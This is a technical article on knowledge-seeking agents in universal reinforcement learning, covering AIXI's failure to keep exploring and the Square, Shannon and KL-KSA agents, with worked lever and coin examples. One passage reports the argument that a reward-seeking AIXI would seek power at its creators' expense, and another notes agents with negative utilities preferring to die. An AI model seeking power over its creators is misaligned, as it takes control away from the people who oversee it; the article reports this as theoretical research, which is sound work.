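# Knowledge-seeking agents and exploration by information gain in universal reinforcement learning

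## Learning agents, and why seeking reward alone explores too little

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealized decision-maker that acts to find out how an unknown world works. It collects no reward and values only what it learns. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, defined the first one in 2011. The idea belongs to universal reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that have unlimited computing time and may face any world a computer program can describe. Nobody can build such agents, but theorists use them as limit cases. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Orseau, put "Universal AI", the theory's ideal agent, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, and they regard that end as well understood in theory.

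Much of the interest in knowledge-seeking comes from a flaw in the best-known ideal agent, which seeks reward. This agent can stop exploring before it has discovered the best thing in its world. More computing power would not help, because it already has as much as it can use. A world with two levers is enough to show the flaw and illustrate the definitions.

### The loop, and a world with two levers

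In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action at each time step and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, π, is a rule that uses the history to pick the next action or to give a probability for each possible action. An environment, ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. The environment the agent actually faces is written μ.

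Textbooks usually also assume that the latest observation holds everything relevant about the past and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), drops both assumptions, and the definitions here mostly follow it. They still make the simplifying assumption that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. This fits a chess program well but a robot less well, because the robot's circuits are part of the world it acts on.

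The two levers are an everyday version of an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). A steady lever pays 1/2 at every pull. A doubtful lever pays 0 until some unknown time step i and 1 at every step from then on, or it never starts paying. The agent sees only the payment. Each possible starting time gives a different environment. In ν₀ the doubtful lever pays from step 0, in ν₁ from step 1, and so on, while in ν∞ it never pays.

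Together these form the environment class, the countable set of environments that the agent thinks possible. The theory assumes that this class contains the true environment. That would be a strong assumption about a real machine if the class were a class of levers, but Leike argues that it is mild for the class of all computable environments, since current physical theories are computable and nothing suggests that the universe isn't.

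### Beliefs, and how they change

The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each environment ν, its degree of belief that ν is the true one. In the lever world, Cohen and colleagues put weight 1/2 on ν∞ and weight 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) on each νᵢ, which gives 1/4 for ν₀, 1/12 for ν₁, 1/24 for ν₂, and so on. All the weights, including the one on ν∞, add up to 1. So the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the doubtful lever ever giving a reward.

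To predict what happens next, the agent averages over all its environments, each with its current weight. The result is the mixture, ξ. Write e for the next observation and reward, and a for the action:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over every ν in the class

At step 0 only ν₀ predicts that the doubtful lever pays, so the mixture gives that outcome probability 1/4. When the outcome arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old weights into new ones, called posterior weights:

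w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

An environment gains weight if it gave the outcome more probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave less. Suppose the agent pulls the doubtful lever at step 0 and gets nothing. This rules out ν₀, which predicted a payment. Every other weight grows by a factor of 4/3 so that the weights still sum to 1, which raises ν∞ from 1/2 to 2/3 and ν₁ from 1/12 to 1/9. Pulling the steady lever changes no weights, because every environment in the class predicts the same 1/2.

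A hand-made prior works for levers, but covering all computable environments requires a general rule. The theory uses one that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Let K(ν) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes ν on some fixed universal computer. The prior weight is 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit halves it. A lever that starts giving reward at step 10¹⁰⁰ has a fairly short program, because that number has a short description. A lever that starts at some patternless hundred-digit step needs a program that spells out the digits, which takes roughly 330 bits. The rule leaves open which universal computer to use, and that choice matters.

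### Value, and the agent AIXI

An agent that cares equally about all future rewards faces a sum that may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount function, which gives the reward at step t a weight γₜ, with weights that add up to something finite. Let Γₜ be the total weight from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is the expected discounted reward from here on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

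V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the expectation when π acts in ν. Always pulling the steady lever has value 1/2 in every lever environment. V*(ν | h) is the best value any policy can achieve in ν after h.

The effective horizon is the number of steps that matter to the agent once it has discounted the future. For a small tolerance ε, it is the smallest k with Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so that at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight Γₜ lies beyond the next k steps. With geometric discounting, where each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, and a tolerance of 1%, the effective horizon is always 44 steps, so it is bounded. With other discount functions it can grow. If the weight falls as a power of t, for example, the horizon lengthens in proportion to the agent's age.

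If the agent knew μ, it would only have to plan, by choosing the policy with the highest value in μ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes what to do when it doesn't: put the mixture ξ in the place of the unknown μ and plan exactly as before. With the simplicity prior over all computable environments, the resulting agent is AIXI:

AIXI = the policy π that maximizes V(π, ξ | h), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

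AIXI looks ahead through a tree of possible futures. For each action, it averages over every possible response, weighted by ξ, assuming it will choose the best action after each response, and repeats this to the end of its horizon. The weights inside ξ change along every branch, so the plan already accounts for what the agent would learn, and the estimated value of an experiment includes the rewards that a discovery would make available. AIXI therefore explores without being told to, as long as it estimates that exploring will lead to more reward. No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter calls the model's major drawback.

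### What it would mean to learn to act well

No agent can act perfectly from the start in an unknown world. A fairer demand is that it should end up acting as well as possible. Tor Lattimore and Hutter gave this demand two precise forms in 2011. Write h(t) for the history before step t. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of the class,

V*(μ | h(t)) − V(π, μ | h(t)) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

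It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds only for the gap averaged over time:

(1/t) · Σ [V*(μ | h(k)) − V(π, μ | h(k))] → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1, where k runs from 1 to t

Suppose an agent in ν∞ pulls the steady lever except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it pulls the useless one. Each pull of the useless lever raises the gap to about 0.05, because the agent loses a reward of 1/2 and the present step carries a tenth of the total weight. These jumps never stop, so the agent is not strongly optimal, but they get rarer, so the average gap goes to zero and the agent is weakly optimal.

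Both definitions compare the agent with the best that any agent could do from its current situation. An agent in a trap, a situation that no action can undo, therefore meets the standard trivially, because nothing it could do would be better.

### The agent that stops exploring

Suppose that a reward-seeking Bayesian agent with the discount factor of 0.9 faces the two levers. Never touching the doubtful one is worth 0.5. What about a single try at step 0? With probability 1/4 the lever pays, the agent sticks with it and gets 1 forever. With probability 3/4 it gets nothing now and goes back to the steady lever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The try is worth

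0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

which beats 0.5. This isn't the best plan available (a single try at step 2 instead comes to about 0.627 by the same arithmetic), but it is enough to prove that the Bayes-optimal agent, the one that maximizes value under ξ, will explore at some point.

Now let the agent try the doubtful lever at step 100 and get nothing. Every environment from ν₀ to ν₁₀₀ is out. The weight of ν∞ climbs to 102/103, and all the environments in which the lever starts paying later share the remaining 1/103. Cohen and colleagues bound the worth of any later try by being as generous as possible to those environments, giving each the maximum value of 1:

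102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

The steady lever gives a reward of 0.5 per step, so the agent doesn't try the doubtful lever again at step 101. Pulling the steady lever teaches it nothing, so its weights stay the same and it makes the same choice at every later step. If the true environment is ν₅₀₀₀, the agent keeps getting 0.5 per step forever, even though the doubtful lever would give 1 from step 5000 on.

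The same bound falls below 0.5 after a failed try at any step from 9 onwards, not just step 100. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the cutoff from just after step 8 to just after step 98, so a more far-sighted agent still gives up, but later.

This problem is quite general. Leike proves that, for any policy a Bayesian agent follows, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value if the true environment is in its model class. But the guarantee covers only what the agent does. Its beliefs about actions it has given up may stay wrong indefinitely, because it gets no more evidence about them.

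Orseau proved this in 2010. In any class that contains all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy, including AIXI's, is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For each such policy there is an environment in which, from some step on, the agent stays exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value. He named this the "good enough effect" because the agent settles on a good enough strategy when it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

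Leike's version of the proof works by contradiction. Take a deterministic world μ with a steady action that gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploring action that leads into a corridor of zero rewards, so long that it fills nearly the whole effective horizon. Suppose the agent enters the corridor infinitely often. Each time it does, at some step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. The agent's estimate of that value converges to the truth, so it must also approach zero at those steps. But because μ is deterministic, observations never contradict it, and the agent's weight on it never falls below the original w(μ). The steady action would earn 1/2 in μ, so the agent's estimate for its best plan is always at least w(μ)/2. The agent must therefore enter the corridor only finitely often, and after some step t₀ it stays away. Now take a second world that is identical up to t₀ and in which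 the exploring action gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never finds out which of the two worlds it is in, because it would have to explore after t₀ to tell them apart.

The agent's choice is arguably defensible, since by its own beliefs the doubtful lever has only a 1/103 chance. Cohen and colleagues, who worry about agents that explore themselves to death, think that giving up exploration when it isn't worth the risk "seems like reasonable behavior". Asymptotic optimality is a peculiar standard in that it ignores how likely an environment is. An agent must eventually do well even in environments it considered very unlikely.

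Judging the agent by its own beliefs is a problem because those beliefs can be nearly anything. For any computable policy, however bad, Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on worlds in which the slightest departure from that policy brings reward 0 forever. AIXI with this prior follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it, so it never discovers that departing would not have this result. It is still Bayes-optimal. Of the eight notions of optimality Leike examines, he finds that only asymptotic optimality is both achievable and independent of the prior. That seems a good reason to take the standard seriously, though it does not reduce the drawbacks of meeting it.

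A Bayesian agent needs no extra incentive to explore in some simpler environments. Hutter showed that if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and the effective horizon keeps growing, then the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Exploring such an environment fully takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible fraction of the horizon as the horizon grows. In the class of all computable environments, however, an agent has to keep exploring forever, for an entire effective horizon at a time, because a reward might become available late and take many steps to reach. Maximizing expected reward doesn't give the agent a reason to explore this much.

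### Measuring what there is to learn

After the failed try at step 100, the doubtful lever can still give the agent information, but not reward. The theory uses three quantities from information theory to measure how much.

Entropy is the expected surprise of a probability distribution p, where an outcome of probability p(x) has a surprise of log₂(1/p(x)) bits:

Ent(p) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

At step 0 the doubtful lever pays with probability 1/4, so the entropy of its outcome is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits. The steady lever's payment has zero entropy.

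The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution, p, is from another, q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence between two distributions is zero only if they agree. Environment ν₀ assigns probability 1 to the lever paying at step 0, while the mixture assigns it probability 1/4, so the divergence of ν₀ from the mixture is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The divergence of the mixture from ν₀ is infinite, because the mixture assigns positive probability to no payment, which has probability 0 under ν₀.

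Information gain applies the KL divergence to the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. It is the divergence of the new weights from the old ones:

IG = Σ w(ν | new h) · log₂(w(ν | new h)/w(ν | old h))

If the lever gives a reward at step 0, the weight of ν₀ rises from 1/4 to 1 and the gain is 2 bits. If it doesn't, each surviving weight is multiplied by 4/3 and the gain is log₂(4/3), about 0.415 bits. The expected gain before the pull is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415, which is 0.81 bits again.

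This equals the entropy of the payment, as it does whenever every environment in the class is deterministic. In stochastic environments, information gain and entropy can differ. Each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit but an information gain of zero. This difference distinguishes Orseau's entropy-seeking agents from the later information-seeking agent, KL-KSA.

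Leike defines information gain as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, instead of as a KL divergence. The two definitions give the same number on average, but in single cases they can differ even in sign. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two environments, then sees something that leaves it at 50–50. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the drop is negative, while the KL version gives a gain of about 0.74 bits. The KL version fits ordinary speech better here, since an agent that finds out it was overconfident has learned something.

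In the lever example, trying the doubtful lever again at step 200, after it failed at step 100, has an expected information gain of about 0.04 bits. The steady lever has an expected gain of zero at every step. An agent that cared only about information would keep pulling the doubtful lever from time to time, regardless of reward.

The idea that learning can itself be a goal is much older than AIXI. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed rating an experiment by how much it reduces, on average, the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about an unknown quantity. This is the experiment's expected information gain. From 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber built the idea of learning as a goal into the reward of artificial learners. In his curious systems, one part learns to predict the world, and another chooses actions and receives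 reward when the predictions improve. It gets no reward for observing what the system can already predict, or in principle for observing pure noise, because the predictions can't improve in either case. In 1995 Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used an information-theoretic reward. Their agent estimated how likely each action was to lead from one state to another, and its reward was the KL divergence between those estimates before and after each new observation. It worked in small worlds with a fixed list of states, and Orseau's agents of 2011 extended the approach to the class of all computable environments.

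## Seeking surprising observations: the Square and Shannon agents

Orseau had two complaints about AIXI. The first was the good enough effect, which can leave the agent at the steady lever for life. The second, made in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), was that some "teacher" has to decide what earns a reward, and therefore what the task is, so AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), adds that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

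His alternative lies halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which predicts sequences with the mixture and the simplicity prior but takes no actions. The knowledge-seeking agent acts, as AIXI does, but its only aim is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau explained the appeal in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He observed that exploring and exploiting are the same thing for such an agent, and he claimed that it can't fake knowledge the way it could fake rewards.

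It is debatable how much autonomy this gives the agent. Someone still chooses its utility and prior, and "learn as much as you can" is as much a designer's instruction as any rule for assigning rewards. However, nobody has to keep supplying rewards while the agent runs.

### From reward to utility

A utility function, u, assigns a number to every history. Orseau's general agent looks through the same tree of possible futures as AIXI, with the same mixture, but it maximizes the expected utility of the histories it may reach:

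V(π, ξ | h) = E[γₜ·u(h(t+1)) + γₜ₊₁·u(h(t+2)) + …]

The expectation assumes that the policy π chooses the actions and the mixture ξ generates the observations. The weights γ determine how much each future step counts. If the utility u is the latest reward in the history, the agent is AIXI. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of such agents, notes that the implemented knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in their utility functions.

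The knowledge-seeking utilities reward the agent for seeing what its mixture held improbable. For a single observation e after action a, they are

Square: u = −ξ(e | h, a)

Shannon: u = −log₂ ξ(e | h, a)

Both agents treat any reward as just another observation. At step 0 in the lever world, where the doubtful lever pays with probability 1/4, a payment from it is worth −0.25 to Square-KSA and no payment is worth −0.75. The steady lever's certain payment is worth −1. Averaging over the outcomes gives −Σ ξ(e)² for Square-KSA and −Σ ξ(e)·log₂ ξ(e) for Shannon-KSA. The agents are named after these formulas, the first a negative sum of squares and the second Shannon's entropy. Square-KSA values the doubtful lever at −0.625 and the steady one at −1, while Shannon-KSA values them at 0.81 bits and 0, so both agents pull the doubtful lever.

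When the agent plans several steps ahead, it can score the whole sequence of coming observations at once. For Shannon-KSA the value of a plan is then the entropy of that sequence:

V(π | h) = −Σ ξ(e…)·log₂ ξ(e…), summed over every possible sequence e… of the next m observations

Shannon-KSA gives a sequence of observations the same total score whether it scores them one by one or all together, because probabilities multiply along a sequence and their logarithms add. Square-KSA does not. It gives two observations of probability 1/2 each a total score of −1 if it scores them separately, but −1/4 if it scores them as a pair. Orseau's original agent scores the whole history once, at a step a fixed distance ahead. The probability of the history so far multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice.

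### Why surprise is learning in a deterministic world

Both utilities score observations without referring to the environments that produce them, although the agent is supposed to learn about its environment. This difference disappears if every environment in the class is deterministic.

Given a history and an action, each deterministic environment predicts one observation. The action therefore groups the environments consistent with the history by the observation they predict. The mixture probability ξ(e) of an observation e is the total weight of the group that predicts it, since all other environments give e probability 0. Observing e permanently rules out every environment outside that group, and Bayes' rule multiplies each surviving weight by 1/ξ(e).

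The information gain is the logarithm of that factor, log₂(1/ξ(e)), which is also the surprise. Shannon-KSA gains one bit each time an observation halves the remaining weight. The share of belief that e rules out is 1 − ξ(e), which is the Square utility plus 1. Adding 1 to every option's utility doesn't change which option is best, so Square-KSA maximizes the share of its beliefs that it expects to rule out.

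Suppose Shannon-KSA faces the two levers and the true environment is ν₅₀₀₀, where the doubtful lever starts paying at step 5000. If the doubtful lever has failed at every earlier step, the mixture gives it a probability of 1/(t+2)² of paying at step t. This probability shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the doubtful lever can still surprise the agent, while the steady lever can't. The agent therefore pulls the doubtful lever at every step. The 5,000 failures from step 0 to step 4999 give it about 1 bit in total, and the payment at step 5000 gives it another 24.6 bits.

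The discovery doesn't help Shannon-KSA get reward, though. Only ν₅₀₀₀ is left, so neither lever can surprise the agent again, and it has no reason to prefer the one that gives a reward of 1. It may well pull the steady lever from then on.

The total of 25.6 bits is the most surprise the agent could have collected. The true environment, μ, predicts every observation correctly, so the mixture gives the actual history a probability of at least μ's prior weight, w(μ). The agent's lifetime surprise therefore can't exceed log₂(1/w(μ)). The prior weight of ν₅₀₀₀ is about 1 in 50 million, so the limit is log₂ of 50 million, or about 25.6 bits. Under the simplicity prior, the limit is K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program for the agent's world.

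### The convergence theorem, and what it measures

Orseau proved that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which determine how far ahead the agent looks at each age. Leike and Hutter (2015) restate the result for Shannon-KSA in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. In the class of all deterministic computable environments, the value of its policy converges to the optimal value with probability 1. The restriction to deterministic environments is essential, as Orseau told MIRI, because random observations remove the cap on total surprise, and the agent can then keep seeking out noise.

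The cap on total surprise shows why an agent of this kind should run out of things to learn. Suppose the agent picks the m-step plan with the highest entropy, carries it out in full and then plans again with the same m. If infinitely many of its plans had entropy above some small ε, then, because there are finitely many possible observations, no single outcome of any of those plans could have a probability above 1 − δ, where δ is a positive number that depends on ε and m. Every outcome of such a plan would therefore bring a surprise of at least log₂(1/(1 − δ)), and the total over infinitely many plans would be infinite, contradicting the cap. So from some point on, the agent expects to learn less than ε from even the best m-step experiment.

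This argument requires a fixed m. A hundred yes-or-no observations have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and a probability of 1/100 spread evenly over them adds more than one bit to a plan's entropy, even though the agent is 99% sure what will happen. An agent that looks further and further ahead could keep finding plans worth one bit while the surprise it actually meets shrinks fast enough to stay under the cap. A theorem of this kind therefore needs a condition on the horizon.

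The convergence applies to the agent's own value, which is measured in surprise. It could not hold for reward in every computable environment, because Shannon-KSA follows a deterministic policy, and Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for reward in all such environments. In the lever example, a deterministic policy that keeps returning to the doubtful lever reopens the gap of 0.05 at every pull in ν∞, where that lever never pays. A policy that stops pulling it for good would, like AIXI, miss the reward if the lever started paying later.

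A randomized policy can avoid both outcomes. If it pulls the doubtful lever with probability 1/t at step t until the lever gives a reward, it still pulls the lever infinitely often in ν∞, but its expected loss at each step shrinks to zero.

An agent that values knowledge doesn't have a similar problem, because the pulls don't sacrifice anything it values. But this makes "strongly asymptotically optimal" a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In ν₅₀₀₀, Shannon-KSA meets the standard perfectly from step 5001 on, since there is nothing left to learn, but it may collect only half the available reward.

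### Where Square and Shannon disagree

Both utilities rise as an observation gets less probable, so one might expect the two agents to make the same choices. They don't. Suppose action A has one outcome of probability 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over 1,024 outcomes, each with probability 1/2048. Action B has four outcomes of probability 1/4. For A, the entropy and the sum of squares are

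1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 11 = 6 bits

(1/2)² + 1024 × (1/2048)² ≈ 0.25024

B has an entropy of 2 bits, and its squared probabilities sum to 0.25. Shannon-KSA favors high entropy, so it chooses A. Square-KSA favors a small sum of squares, so it chooses B, whose sum is smaller by 0.00024.

Suppose action A has one outcome with probability 1/2 and 1,024 rare outcomes that share the other half equally, while action B has four equally likely outcomes. In a deterministic world, B always rules out 75% of the agent's belief weight. A rules out 50% half the time and 99.95% the other half, which averages just under 75%, so Square-KSA chooses B. Square-KSA treats going from 75% to 99.95% as about the same gain as going from 50% to 75%, because each step rules out about a quarter of the original weight. Shannon-KSA counts how many times the remaining weight halves, and a rare outcome of A halves it eleven times,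 to 1/2048 of the original. A averages six halvings and B two, so Shannon-KSA chooses A. If A had a billion rare outcomes instead of 1,024, its entropy would rise from 6 bits to about 16, but its sum of squared probabilities would still be above B's 0.25, so Square-KSA would still choose B.

Shannon-KSA's ranking seems better for an agent that is supposed to identify its environment, since a single rare outcome can provide most of the information it needs. But Square-KSA's preference is defensible, because B guarantees two bits, while A yields only one bit half the time.

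Largely ignoring long tails of unlikely outcomes even helps Square-KSA converge. If a plan is expected to rule out at least a fraction ε of the agent's beliefs, then the squared probabilities of its outcomes sum to at most 1 − ε, so no outcome has probability above √(1 − ε), however many outcomes there are. For an agent that carries out each plan in full and scores it as a whole, the argument from the cap therefore works even if the plans keep getting longer.

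### When the probabilities don't add up to 1

The mixture's probabilities have added up to 1 so far, but they don't for the class of all computable environments. An environment in this class is a program, and some programs produce a few observations and then compute forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so the mixture includes them and gives some probability to the case where no further observation arrives. A distribution over observations whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 is called a semimeasure.

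Leike and Hutter give an example in which this makes the Shannon agent choose an action from which it learns nothing. The two possible environments each have prior weight 1/2, and the agent cares only about the next observation. Action α produces a 0 in the first environment and a 1 in the second, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. Action β produces a 0 with probability 0.5 in either environment, and otherwise the environment ends, so only α can help the agent distinguish the two environments.

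Under the mixture, α gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.05 each, and β gives 0 a probability of 0.5. Put these numbers into the entropy formula as they stand:

α: 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.432

β: 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5

So the agent prefers β. Leike and Hutter argue that it wrongly counts entropy that comes from the chance of an ending as knowledge. They fix this with Solomonoff's normalization, which rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The two outcomes of α then have probability 1/2 each, so α is worth 1 bit, while β is worth nothing because its only outcome is certain. The normalized mixture predicts at least as well as the original. They also show that a program can compute a near-optimal Shannon agent in the limit, meaning that its answers eventually settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when they have.

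Normalization has a questionable side, however. It gives α credit for a full bit even though the environment ends nine times out of ten before the agent sees anything. It makes sense if the missing probability is a mere defect of the mixture, but not if the environment might really stop. In that case the natural move is to count the ending as a third outcome, and the agent goes wrong again:

| Treatment of the missing probability | α | β |
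|---|---|---|
| Ignored, mixture left as it is | 0.432 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Rescaled away by normalization | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Counted as an outcome of its own | 0.569 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain, with the ending as an outcome | 0.1 bits | 0 bits |

If the world's ending counts as an outcome, β is a fair coin toss over whether the world continues. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit but gives the agent no information about which environment it is in. The last row shows what the agent could learn about its environment, which is a 10% chance of one bit from α.

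### A general theory of utilities for AIXI

A general theory of utility-seeking agents must also specify how to treat histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions. Part of their motive is safety, because in pursuing reward AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose, which makes a theory of agents with other goals worthwhile. They say that their framework covers the Square and Shannon agents, and that Orseau hinted at such a theory in his general setting but did not develop it rigorously.

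Their main condition on the utility function is continuity. Roughly, later events must have less and less effect on the utility of a long history. Without that condition there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, at any step t, for a payoff of 1 − 1/t with no discounting. It should press at some point, but pressing one step later is always better. A knowledge-seeking agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps meets the condition because its utility depends only on the first m observations and actions. Its utility also depends on the mixture, but this is not a problem because the prior and the history together determine every probability in the mixture.

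On one of Wyeth and Hutter's two readings, the missing probability is the agent's chance of death, and the theory must assign a utility to histories that stop. If Square-KSA adds up a utility of −ξ at every step, each step of life scores between −1 and 0, so a history that stops and scores 0 from then on is at least as good as any that continues. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already found suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative. Using 1 − ξ instead removes the incentive to die, although the choice between the two utilities makes no difference in a world that can't end. Shannon-KSA doesn't have the problem, because surprise is never negative.

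On the other reading, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, and the agent assumes the worst. It takes the lowest expected utility over every way of distributing that probability among the possible continuations, which can be calculated with the Choquet integral. In Leike and Hutter's example, where the utility is surprise under the normalized mixture, α has a value of 1 bit on this reading and 0.1 bits on the death reading, which assigns an ending a utility of 0. Action β has a value of 0 on both readings, so the agent chooses α either way.

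Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They do find that the pessimistic reading has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below, which isn't true in general on the death reading. They also prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous. They don't prove anything about whether such an agent eventually learns its environment, and they note that such guarantees are hard to get in so general a setting.

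## Seeking information about the world: KL-KSA

The Square and Shannon agents learn about the world only if the world is deterministic. Shannon-KSA gets 1 bit of surprise from every toss of a coin it already knows to be fair, so it has no reason to stop tossing the coin even though it has nothing left to learn from it.

Richer sources of noise trap these agents even more firmly. In the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, which implemented the agents in software, Aslanides (2017) points out that a good enough noise generator, such as a detuned television, can stop them from exploring. Suppose the screen shows 16 dots, each black or white at random. Every picture has a probability of 1/65,536, so Shannon-KSA gets 16 bits at every step it watches. An experiment would need more than 65,536 possible outcomes to beat that in a single step. Square-KSA has the same problem. Its utility can't go above 0, and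 the screen already gives it −1/65,536 per step, so nothing else can be noticeably more attractive.

In a deterministic world, the agent's lifetime surprise can't exceed log₂(1/w(μ)). Chance adds a term to that limit:

lifetime surprise ≤ log₂(1/w(μ)) + log₂(1/μ(h))

Here μ(h) is the probability that the true environment assigns to everything the agent has observed. The added term is the surprise that would remain for an observer who knew the true environment, and it grows with every coin toss.

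Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, responded with KL-KSA, an agent that tries to gather as much information as possible about an unknown environment that may involve chance. It works with any countable class of environments, though they concentrate on the class of all computable ones.

### Valuing a change of belief

KL-KSA's utility at each step k is its information gain, IGₖ. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of these gains:

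V(π, ξ | h) = E[γₜ·IGₜ + γₜ₊₁·IGₜ₊₁ + …]

The agent doesn't know μ, so it takes the expectation under the mixture ξ, as the Square and Shannon agents do. Leike and Hutter use an undiscounted variant in which the agent maximizes the information it receives up to a fixed step m.

The utility refers only to beliefs, so it isn't obvious which actions the agent will prefer. A short calculation answers this. Take a single step, leave out the history and the action to keep the formulas short, and average the gain over every observation e that the mixture considers possible:

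E[IG] = Σ ξ(e) · Σ w(ν | e) · log₂(w(ν | e)/w(ν)), summed over every e and every ν

Bayes' rule says that w(ν | e) = w(ν)·ν(e)/ξ(e). The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore ν(e)/ξ(e), and the product ξ(e)·w(ν | e) in front of it is w(ν)·ν(e). Substituting both and summing over the observations first gives

E[IG] = Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(e) · log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)) = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ)

The expected information gain of an action is the average divergence of the environments from the mixture, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The gain is positive if the environments the agent considers plausible assign different probabilities to the action's outcome. If they all assign the same probabilities, so does the mixture, and the gain is zero however random the outcome is.

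Splitting the logarithm shows how KL-KSA differs from Shannon-KSA:

E[IG] = Ent(ξ) − Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν)

Shannon-KSA maximizes Ent(ξ), the entropy of the outcome under the agent's beliefs. KL-KSA subtracts the part due to noise, which is the entropy the outcome would still have, on average, if the agent knew which environment it was in. In a deterministic class the noise term is zero, so the two agents have the same expected utility.

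*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several formal accounts of why an agent might act without outside reward, writes KL-KSA's objective as the mutual information between the agent's future sensor readings and the parameters that define its environment. Mutual information measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. It is symmetric, so the readings would reveal as much about the environment as knowing the environment would reveal about the readings.

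Aslanides, like Leike, defines the gain as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This agrees on average with the KL definition if each environment's probabilities add up to 1, but it may not if environments can end, as they can in the class of all programs. Suppose one environment never ends and another ends at the next step with probability 1/2, and the agent gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent survives the step, its weights become 1/3 and 2/3. It has learned something, but the entropy of its beliefs has gone up. Survival is the only outcome the agent can observe, so the expected drop in entropy is negative. The KL version of the gain is never negative.

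### Two coins under three measures

An agent can toss a fair coin or a bent one. The bent coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, so Ent(ξ) is 1 bit for each. A coin with a known bias of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits. KL-KSA subtracts this entropy, so it values the first toss of the bent coin at 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

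Suppose the first toss comes up heads. The weight of the heads-biased possibility rises to 0.9, and the mixture now gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The entropy of the next toss is 0.680 bits, so its expected information gain is 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. The table gives the expected utility of a single toss for each agent.

| Action | Square-KSA | Shannon-KSA | KL-KSA |
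|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, any toss | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Bent coin, first toss | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Bent coin, second toss | −0.705 | 0.680 bits | 0.211 bits |
| Bent coin, once the agent knows its bias | −0.82 | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |

The Square and Shannon agents can't distinguish a fair coin from an untossed bent one. After one toss of the bent coin, they prefer the fair one forever. KL-KSA tosses only the bent coin.

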